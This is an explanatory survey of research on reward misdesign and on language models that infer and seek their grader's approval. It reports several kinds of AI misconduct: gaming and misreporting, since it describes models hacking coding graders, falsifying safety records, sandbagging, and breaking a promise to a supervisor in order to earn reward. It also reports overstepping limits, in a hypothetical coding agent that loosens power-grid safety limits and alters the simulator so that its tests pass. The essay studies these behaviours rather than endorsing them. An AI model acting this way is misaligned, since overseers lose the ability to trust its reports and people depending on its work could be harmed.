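In practice, designers seem to adjust rewards until the agent behaves well in training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on how research teams chose the rewards in their published papers on self-driving cars. When asked, all eight teams that explained their process said they had used trial and error until they were satisfied with the agent's policy.

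The agent also needs a record of the environments in which the designer tested the reward, and such records may be poor. Only one of the ten driving papers in the same study thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. If the agent wrongly believes that the designer tested the reward on lava, it will take the missing penalty as a sign that lava is harmless.

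Sometimes the written reward leads to bad behaviour even in training. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) point out that this happens in all four of their test environments. In one, a simulated pandemic, the written reward leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, and the agent keeps strict rules in place when few people are infected. Inverse reward design would treat this behaviour as evidence that the designer wanted strict rules.

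Their own method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the written reward but adds a learned correction:

1. An agent trains on the current reward.
2. A person compares its runs with those of a reference policy, which need not be very good.
3. Where the person's choice contradicts the written reward, the correction mainly lowers the reward of the rejected run instead of raising that of the preferred one.
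4. The agent trains again with the corrected reward.

In all four environments, the final policies matched or beat those from every other method tested, including methods that learn a reward from comparisons alone. The comparisons came from a simulated person who knew the true reward. In one environment, where the agent gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, training much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse, so the reward must still have had some faults.

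*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the worst-case planning but drops the model of the designer. It considers every reward function that could be the true one, given a fixed correlation with the written reward, and trains the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. In five environments, this gave better worst-case results than ORPO, an earlier method. The method doesn't require knowing where the designer tested the reward, but someone has to choose how strong a correlation to assume.

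### Asking instead of avoiding

Worst-case planning makes a robot avoid everything unfamiliar. In the lava example, it takes the detour even if the strange red squares are worth 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason. They suggest the robot use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) developed this idea. In its example, Alice wants an agent to buy her plane tickets. She corrects its reward until it picks the right flight from a training list, but she forgets to penalise overnight flights because the agent never wrongly picked one. The agent asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would lead it to buy an \$8 daytime flight and one that would lead it to buy a \$6 overnight flight. Neither is the best flight on the list,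 so her original reward did not show which she preferred. Her choice of the \$8 flight shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

A perfect designer picking the best of five possible reward functions can give only five different answers, whereas a series of pairwise choices can reveal any of 120 rankings. In tests with simulated designers, agents that asked as few as five small questions did better in new environments than agents using plain inverse reward design. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (2023) objects that the method assumes all the components of the reward are known in advance and that users understand how these affect the agent's behaviour.

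A robot can also propose environments in which to test the reward. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have it search a large collection of simulated environments for the one where a revised reward would give it the most information about the true reward. The environments it picks tend to be edge cases where the current reward fails. In tests with simulated designers and robotics experts on a driving task, this method found harder test cases and sped up design. It works best if the collection covers everything the robot will meet, so someone still has to include hazards such as lava in the simulator.

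### Instructions as evidence of intent

Language model agents have the same problem with instructions. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a prompt as the written reward and the user's intent as the true one. The intent includes requirements the user never stated and rules out options they had already rejected. An agent can therefore follow a prompt exactly and still fail to do what the user wanted.

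A request can also be based on a mistaken belief about the world. In an example from *BASIS* (2026), a user sees an error message about a missing software module and misjudges its cause. Doing exactly what the user asks doesn't fix the error, because the agent needs to switch to a different software environment. The paper describes inferring the user's belief in Bayesian terms, where a belief is likely if it is plausible given what the user saw and explains what they said.

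Like inverse reward design, this inference can fail if its model of the person is wrong. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), language models built structures from instructions that sometimes left out details. They filled the gaps sensibly when the speaker relied on context, but when the speaker meant every instruction literally, they kept favouring the reading that context suggested, even after frequent errors.

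*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) has an agent sample several interpretations of the user's goal and several possible next actions for each. This helps the agent separate doubts about the goal, which are a reason to ask the user, from doubts about the facts, which it can check itself. Asking whether lava matters helps the robot only if it can also tell that the red squares are lava.

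### What a very capable agent does with an imperfect reward

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask what happens if an agent is extremely good at maximizing the written reward. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software for a power grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. This risks a catastrophic blackout. An agent acting at random would pose less of this risk because it would rarely get a code change accepted.

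They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which is no higher than the value of the best policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a written reward $\hat{r}$ must contain about the true reward $r^*$ to keep expected performance at or above the threshold:

$$I(r^*; \hat{r}) \ge \frac{1}{p}\, d_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\, \|\, \mathrm{Bern}(\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2)\right)$$

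$I$ is the information in bits. $\bar{V}$ and $\bar{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximizes a reward function unrelated to what the designer wants. $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how different two biased coins are if they land heads with the two probabilities in brackets. Each outcome has some probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and $p$ is the largest of these probabilities. A small $p$ raises the requirement because any one safe outcome the designer describes will probably turn out to be impossible, so the designer has to cover many alternatives.

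If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far larger, since describing a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes and the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These are rough guesses, and how much the theorem matters in practice depends on them.

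It also depends on several assumptions:

- The designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent then knows the environment and finds the policy with the highest expected written reward.
- Reward depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.
- Which outcomes are achievable is unrelated to which are good.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that it is bad to trample roses gives no information about tulips.

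The last assumption is the least realistic. A second theorem relaxes it by letting outcomes within known groups share the same reward, but the groups must still be independent. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement can remain just as large, and they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

A third theorem shows that weaker optimization can help. Under a mild condition, some written reward lets a suitably limited agent do better than the best uninformed policy, however few bits the designer can supply. The limit keeps the agent's choices close to those of uninformed policies, much as companies keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning. The theorem doesn't show how to find such a reward or limit.

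*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, by the same researchers, measures the damage differently. It compares an agent's performance with the value of not deploying the agent and the value of an arbitrary course of events unrelated to people's wishes. In one of the paper's gridworlds, these values are about 7.8 and 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has lost half of the difference. On this scale, knocking over a vase does very little damage, while replacing a carefully built Minecraft city with random blocks destroys nearly all the value.

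The main theorem still applies to inverse reward design even if the robot cautiously computes a worst-case score for every outcome before it learns about its new environment, because those scores are a fixed reward function. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that keeps asking questions and revising its reward after deployment. Marklund and colleagues consider this a promising way to reduce the risk without limiting what the agent can do, but they haven't established when it would prevent a catastrophe.

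## Language models that infer what their grader rewards

Marklund and colleagues define the agent in their theorems as one that maximizes its written reward. Training doesn't guarantee that an agent will do this, since it can collect plenty of reward without representing reward at all. Language models are a special case because they learn about tests, graders and reinforcement learning from text before their own training by reward begins. They can therefore guess what will be rewarded in a task that has never given them a reward.

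### Why reward need not become a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner starts from the idea that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations during training, and so builds up the routines behind those actions. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is presumably dealing with rubbish and bins, so it develops routines for spotting rubbish and picking it up. Turner argues that although the robot may later learn what the button does, it would have no reason to press it, because training never built up a routine for seeking reward. A robot that cares about tidy rooms might even avoid the button, since pressing it could change what the robot cares about.

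Training selects agents for high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets its reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training equally favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects. Similarly, evolution selected animals for genetic fitness, yet animals don't pursue genetic fitness as such. In effect, "get reward" is one more goal that fits the data, like "get to the end" in CoinRun.

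The convergence guarantee for Q-learning doesn't settle the matter either, because it holds only for an agent that keeps trying every action, including pressing the button, and real-world agents don't explore that thoroughly.

Turner does describe how an agent could come to seek reward. If someone eats a pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, that thought gets part of the credit and will influence more decisions in future. Training on a wide range of tasks could have a similar effect, because thoughts about reward can help in every task, unlike a routine for solving mazes. A note added in 2023 limits the post to model-free policy-gradient methods, and Turner had not analysed agents that start out as pretrained language models. Such models already have the concept of a grader, and companies train them on many kinds of graded tasks, but whether they come to use that concept is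 an empirical question.

### Reasoning about the grader during o3's training

In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya looked for reasoning of this kind in the company's o3 model, released in 2025. They compared checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) from a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training.

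In tabletop games, a player who uses knowledge from outside the game is metagaming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya apply the word to a model that reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario it is in. For example, a model told not to use code considered whether a monitor would notice if it ran some while working out its answer.

Metagaming became more common in tests of both capabilities and alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. A narrower kind of remark, that the situation looks like an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples in the alignment tests, although this training included no alignment tasks. The remark stayed at zero in the capability tests, so the model wasn't making it everywhere. The model also searched its surroundings for a grader more often.

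Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In a test where the model can falsify safety records, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. Incentives did affect it. In another test, remarks about being evaluated became much more frequent over training in the version where the model learns that a high score will block its deployment, but not in the version where a low score will.

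The model's reasoning about reward is a poor guide to what it will do. In one survey, the model could give a safety board false copies of its answers. It considered a growing range of things that might earn reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended about where it began. Schoen and Nitishinskaya caution that the chain of thought often doesn't reveal why the model took a misaligned action. A model may also recognise an alignment test but guess wrongly what it rewards. The researchers found no sign of the malicious persona that some other misaligned models adopt.

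One critic objects to the concept of metagaming itself. A language model receives only text, the critic argues, and working out who wrote a text and why is part of understanding it. Only the test designer knows where the scenario ends, and a model that asks whether it should think about the grader is already thinking about something outside the scenario. The objection is fair for contrived prompts, which would make any careful reader wonder about their purpose. The concept works better in clear cases, such as when a model decides not to cheat only because someone might be monitoring it, although the task mentions no monitor. The objection concerns whether metagaming is a fault, not whether it increased, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya agree that it isn't harmful in itself.

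Later training, including safety training, changed the picture unevenly. The table compares the last capabilities checkpoint with the released o3:

| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
| Falsifying safety records | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring low | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The large drop in the second row could mean the model had learned to be honest for the right reasons, or had stopped writing such thoughts down. OpenAI was still trying to determine which. Metagaming seems rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns.

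The post *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a simpler test on the same line of models. The prompt asks for one kind of number, while a stray tag hints that another kind earns reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released o3. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt described doing so as misaligned or warned that people would review its reasoning. It didn't follow the hint when the tag had a name like "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't responding to any odd tag. In the comments, researchers disagree about how much safety training removed the tendency from o3 and how much it only hid it.

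### Why prompts are a poor test

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) try to measure how much a model's beliefs about its grader affect what it does. Most of the team works at OpenAI or at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They define reward-seeking as the extent to which a model has a concept of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what earns that grader's approval. A model can be reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or only to avoid modification. Turner's robot is not reward-seeking, because it earns reward without thinking about it. The grader can also be a test's scoring program or a monitor that watches a model in use.

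Some of this behaviour does not show up in the chain of thought. In tests designed to provoke it, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of samples but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

An easier alternative is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, along with an opposite preference held by the user, and see which one the model follows. This could fail if the model doesn't treat the prompt as true, or if it detects a test and does whatever it infers the tester wants.

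Højmark and colleagues tried this method anyway. When they instructed a model to favour a particular party, the results clearly identified that party. Without such instructions, both o3 checkpoints leaned towards the grader, but which leaned further depended on where in the prompt the preferences appeared. GPT-5.5's results were even less stable. With the preferences in the user's message, it favoured the grader over users by 40 percentage points and over OpenAI's leadership by 19. After the researchers added one line that tends to make models think about being tested, it leaned slightly against the grader in both comparisons.

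The researchers had expected the method to show more reward-seeking in the late checkpoint, and they also count its failure to do so against it. This argument is partly circular, because their expectation could have been wrong. The reversal in GPT-5.5 is better evidence against the method, since one extra line should not change a model's goals.

### Instilling a belief with synthetic documents

Højmark and colleagues therefore change the belief before the test, through synthetic document finetuning:

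1. They write a description of a world in which the belief is true.
2. A language model breaks the description down into separate facts.
3. The same model turns these facts into about 4,600 invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers.
4. The model under study trains to predict the text of these documents, just as it did with ordinary text in pretraining.

The test prompt then doesn't mention the grader. The documents describe only what somebody rewards or prefers. They never show a model acting on that information, because the model being tested might just copy the behaviour.

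Most of the beliefs are about harmless points of programming style. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a list comprehension. Both are correct, so a model that switches from one to the other is probably doing so to match somebody's preference.

If a model learns only that its grader rewards comprehensions, and then starts writing them, it isn't necessarily trying to please the grader, because it may have concluded from the same documents that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar inference in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After they finetuned it on documents about an invented EU regulation that required comprehensions, the model reasoned that the leadership must want to comply, and wrote comprehensions. They call this belief transfer.

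To rule it out, they give one copy of the model the beliefs that the grader prefers comprehensions and that users prefer loops, and give a second copy the same beliefs with the preferences swapped. Other pairings replace the users with OpenAI's leadership or with the EU regulation. The EU regulation serves as a control because models have little reason to act on it.

### The grader gap

In a summary of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers define the grader gap as the difference between the two copies:

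$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

$R$ is the share of outputs that have a feature $f$, such as a comprehension. In the first copy, the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers its opposite, $\neg f$. In the second copy, their preferences are swapped.

Suppose the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%. The gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users instead would have a negative gap. A model that tends to write comprehensions regardless, and does so 90% of the time in both copies, would have a gap of zero.

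Percentage points can mislead near 0% and 100%, where a rate has little room to change. For most comparisons, the researchers therefore use log-odds, replacing each rate $R$ with $\log(R/(1-R))$ before subtracting. On this scale, a rise from 98% to 99% is about as large as a rise from 50% to 67%, because both roughly double the odds.

The most striking result concerns honesty. In a coding test, the model must promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool. One copy of each checkpoint learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. With breaking the promise as the feature $f$, the gaps work out as follows:

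| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.21 |

For the late checkpoint, the log-odds are $\log(0.87/0.13) = 1.90$ and $\log(0.09/0.91) = -2.31$, which differ by 4.21. Both copies of this checkpoint mostly did what the grader rewarded rather than what the leadership wanted. In one chain of thought, the model recalled the leadership's demand for honesty, reasoned that the grader would run tests, and decided to break its promise.

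The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before this finetuning, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Its behavior changed when it came to believe that the grader rewards honesty, and it then kept its promise in nine cases out of ten. In a second test, where the model could falsify a report to regulators, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

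The style experiments covered four checkpoints and 14 coding tests, with 36 finetuned models per checkpoint. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew over training in comparisons with the users, the leadership and the EU. Gaps between pairs of those other parties changed much less, so the model had not just become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The growth was clear in some tests and doubtful in others, and in a coding task combined with an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users probably shrank.

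Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained by reinforcement learning until they cheated on coding tasks. For the first, based on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on comprehensions rose from 33 points before the training to 86 after. For the second, based on Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood's researchers had independently reported that the first model took to reward hacking faster than the second and reasoned about reward more openly. The documents didn't mention any of the tricks the models had learned, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned to attend to the grader in general and had not only memorised exploits.

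### Checks on the measure

To test whether the gap identifies whom a model is trying to please, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between grader and users on comprehensions was 81 points.

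On three other coding tests, the version trained to please users showed a slight preference for the grader instead. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to its training, which had to overcome the original model's leaning towards the grader and was less successful than the training of the other two versions. Its gaps did move towards users compared with the original's. The explanation is plausible, but they could offer it only because they knew the version was meant to favour users. With an unfamiliar model, nobody could tell such a failure from a real preference for the grader.

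They also tested other explanations for the growing gap in o3:

- **Better memory of the documents.** All four checkpoints could answer direct questions about the grader's preferences almost perfectly. The late one did bring up the documents more often while working. The gap still grew among samples that recalled the preferences correctly, but on ten of the tests these made up at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples.
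- **Longer reasoning.** The late checkpoint had the larger gap even among samples of similar length.
- **Less believable documents about the other parties.** The late checkpoint rated all the documents as slightly less realistic, by similar amounts for every party. A model's stated opinion of a document may not reflect how much it learned from it.
- **A closer link between graders and code.** A better programmer might associate coding style with graders more than with users. The researchers consider this unlikely because the gap also grew in tests built around ethical conflicts. They suggest a direct check, which is to set the grader against Python's official style guide, but have not run it.

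The style results are harder to interpret because, in the four tests where the researchers counted, the checkpoints' reasoning mentioned the grader's preferences far more than anyone else's, which rarely came up. A checkpoint that uses the grader's style may therefore not have considered what users want at all. Højmark and colleagues see selective recall as a symptom of whom a model is trying to please, because each of their specially trained versions of gpt-oss-120b best recalled the preferences of the party it favoured. Even so, ignoring users is a different fault from overruling them, and the gap alone doesn't show which occurred.

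The main limit on the o3 results is that the checkpoints had no safety training. The results show what capabilities training did in one run of one model, not how the released o3 behaves. The 33-point gap in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b shows that a released model can favour the grader too. Most of the tasks were short. A small gap could also mean that the documents hadn't worked, and the researchers had to revise the documents and the training procedure many times before they got reliable results. Future models might also notice that somebody had planted a belief in them. The researchers found one sign of such suspicion in a search of about 80,000 samples, but a model could be suspicious without writing it down.

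For newer models, Højmark and colleagues cite less direct evidence from Anthropic's reports on its own models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The model evidently used this representation to earn reward, but the result doesn't show what it would do if the grader's scoring conflicted with what the model's developers wanted.

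### How often agents exploit their graders

Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model can cheat out of habit without representing its grader, and a reward-seeker will behave well if it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured only reward hacking. It gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek realistic multi-step tasks, each with an honest solution and opportunities for a shortcut. The prompt didn't mention evaluation or monitoring.

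The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each model attempted only 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so a model with a measured rate of 0% could still have a true rate of a few percent. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Højmark and colleagues report that in June 2026 the evaluation group METR recorded a higher rate of cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

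The most useful comparison is between DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share an architecture and pretraining. V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitating examples, exploited the grader in 0.6% of runs. R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The gap fits the idea that reinforcement learning encourages reward hacking, but all their training after pretraining differed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

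In 72% of the episodes with an exploit, the model explained its choice in its chain of thought, often describing it as a legitimate way to solve the problem. Such explanations show that the exploit was deliberate, but not that the model was thinking about reward. Making the environments more secure cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without reducing task success. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, where an honest solution took more work.

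### Beliefs that later training didn't respect

Models that learn to hack rewards sometimes become misaligned in other ways, such as helping with harmful requests or undermining oversight. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A known remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt describes reward hacking as acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to hack but doesn't become misaligned in other ways. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) asked whether synthetic documents could provide the same protection in advance, including for training whose prompts the developer doesn't control.

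They generated about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them together with ordinary text. Afterwards the model described reward hacking favourably, defended this view in debates and approved of its own hacks, so by the usual tests it had acquired the belief.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach it to hack. On a scale where higher scores mean more misalignment, four runs with the document-trained model ended between 0.37 and 0.55. Five runs that began without the documents ended between 0.25 and 0.36, so the documents had increased misalignment. Models trained with an inoculation prompt and no documents scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

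Jose and Stastny trained another copy of the model on documents that linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, two things the original model didn't connect. After this copy learned to hack, it appealed to consequences much more often when answering ethical questions. They conclude that documents can create a new association but don't easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that a model learns in pretraining. They tested only one model in one training environment, and they acknowledge that a larger or more specific set of documents might have overridden the old association.

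This doesn't directly undermine the grader gap, because Højmark and colleagues measure behaviour straight after the finetuning, when Jose and Stastny's model also acted on its new belief. It does matter for developers who hope to use documents to correct what a model has learned from its grader, because the model may endorse the correction and still generalise from its next round of training as if it had never seen those documents.

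### How a grader's flaws can spread

The models in the style experiments learned from documents what a grader would reward and applied this in coding tasks, though none had ever received a reward for using comprehensions. The documents conveyed the reward function well without any reward samples. If a grader rewards what its designers want, a model that can infer the grader's criteria needs fewer samples and may behave well in situations its training never covered.

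The same ability spreads the grader's mistakes to other subjects. Suppose a grader for history essays gives higher marks to answers that sound certain. A model that learns only from samples may become overconfident about history, and perhaps about similar subjects. A reward-seeking model could infer that the grader rewards certainty. If it expected a similar grader for medicine or law, it could then sound certain there too, even if its training included no questions on those subjects.

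More varied training helped in CoinRun but offers little protection here. In CoinRun, moving the coin away from the end of the level separates the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end, because only getting the coin is rewarded. No training task can separate "do what the developers intend" from "do what the grader rewards" in this way, because both goals earn the same reward when the grader is right, and the second earns more when the grader is wrong. Højmark and colleagues add that training against a particular misbehaviour may change only what the model believes the grader rewards in that setting. A good score on an alignment test may likewise reflect only the model's beliefs about the grader. The late o3 checkpoint, for example, kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

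Developers can reduce the problem by repairing the grader, because a reward-seeking model that notices the change should adjust its behaviour wherever it expects that grader. The repair doesn't let them control what the model does when it expects no grader. That behaviour depends on whatever else the model has learned to care about, which the grader gap doesn't measure.
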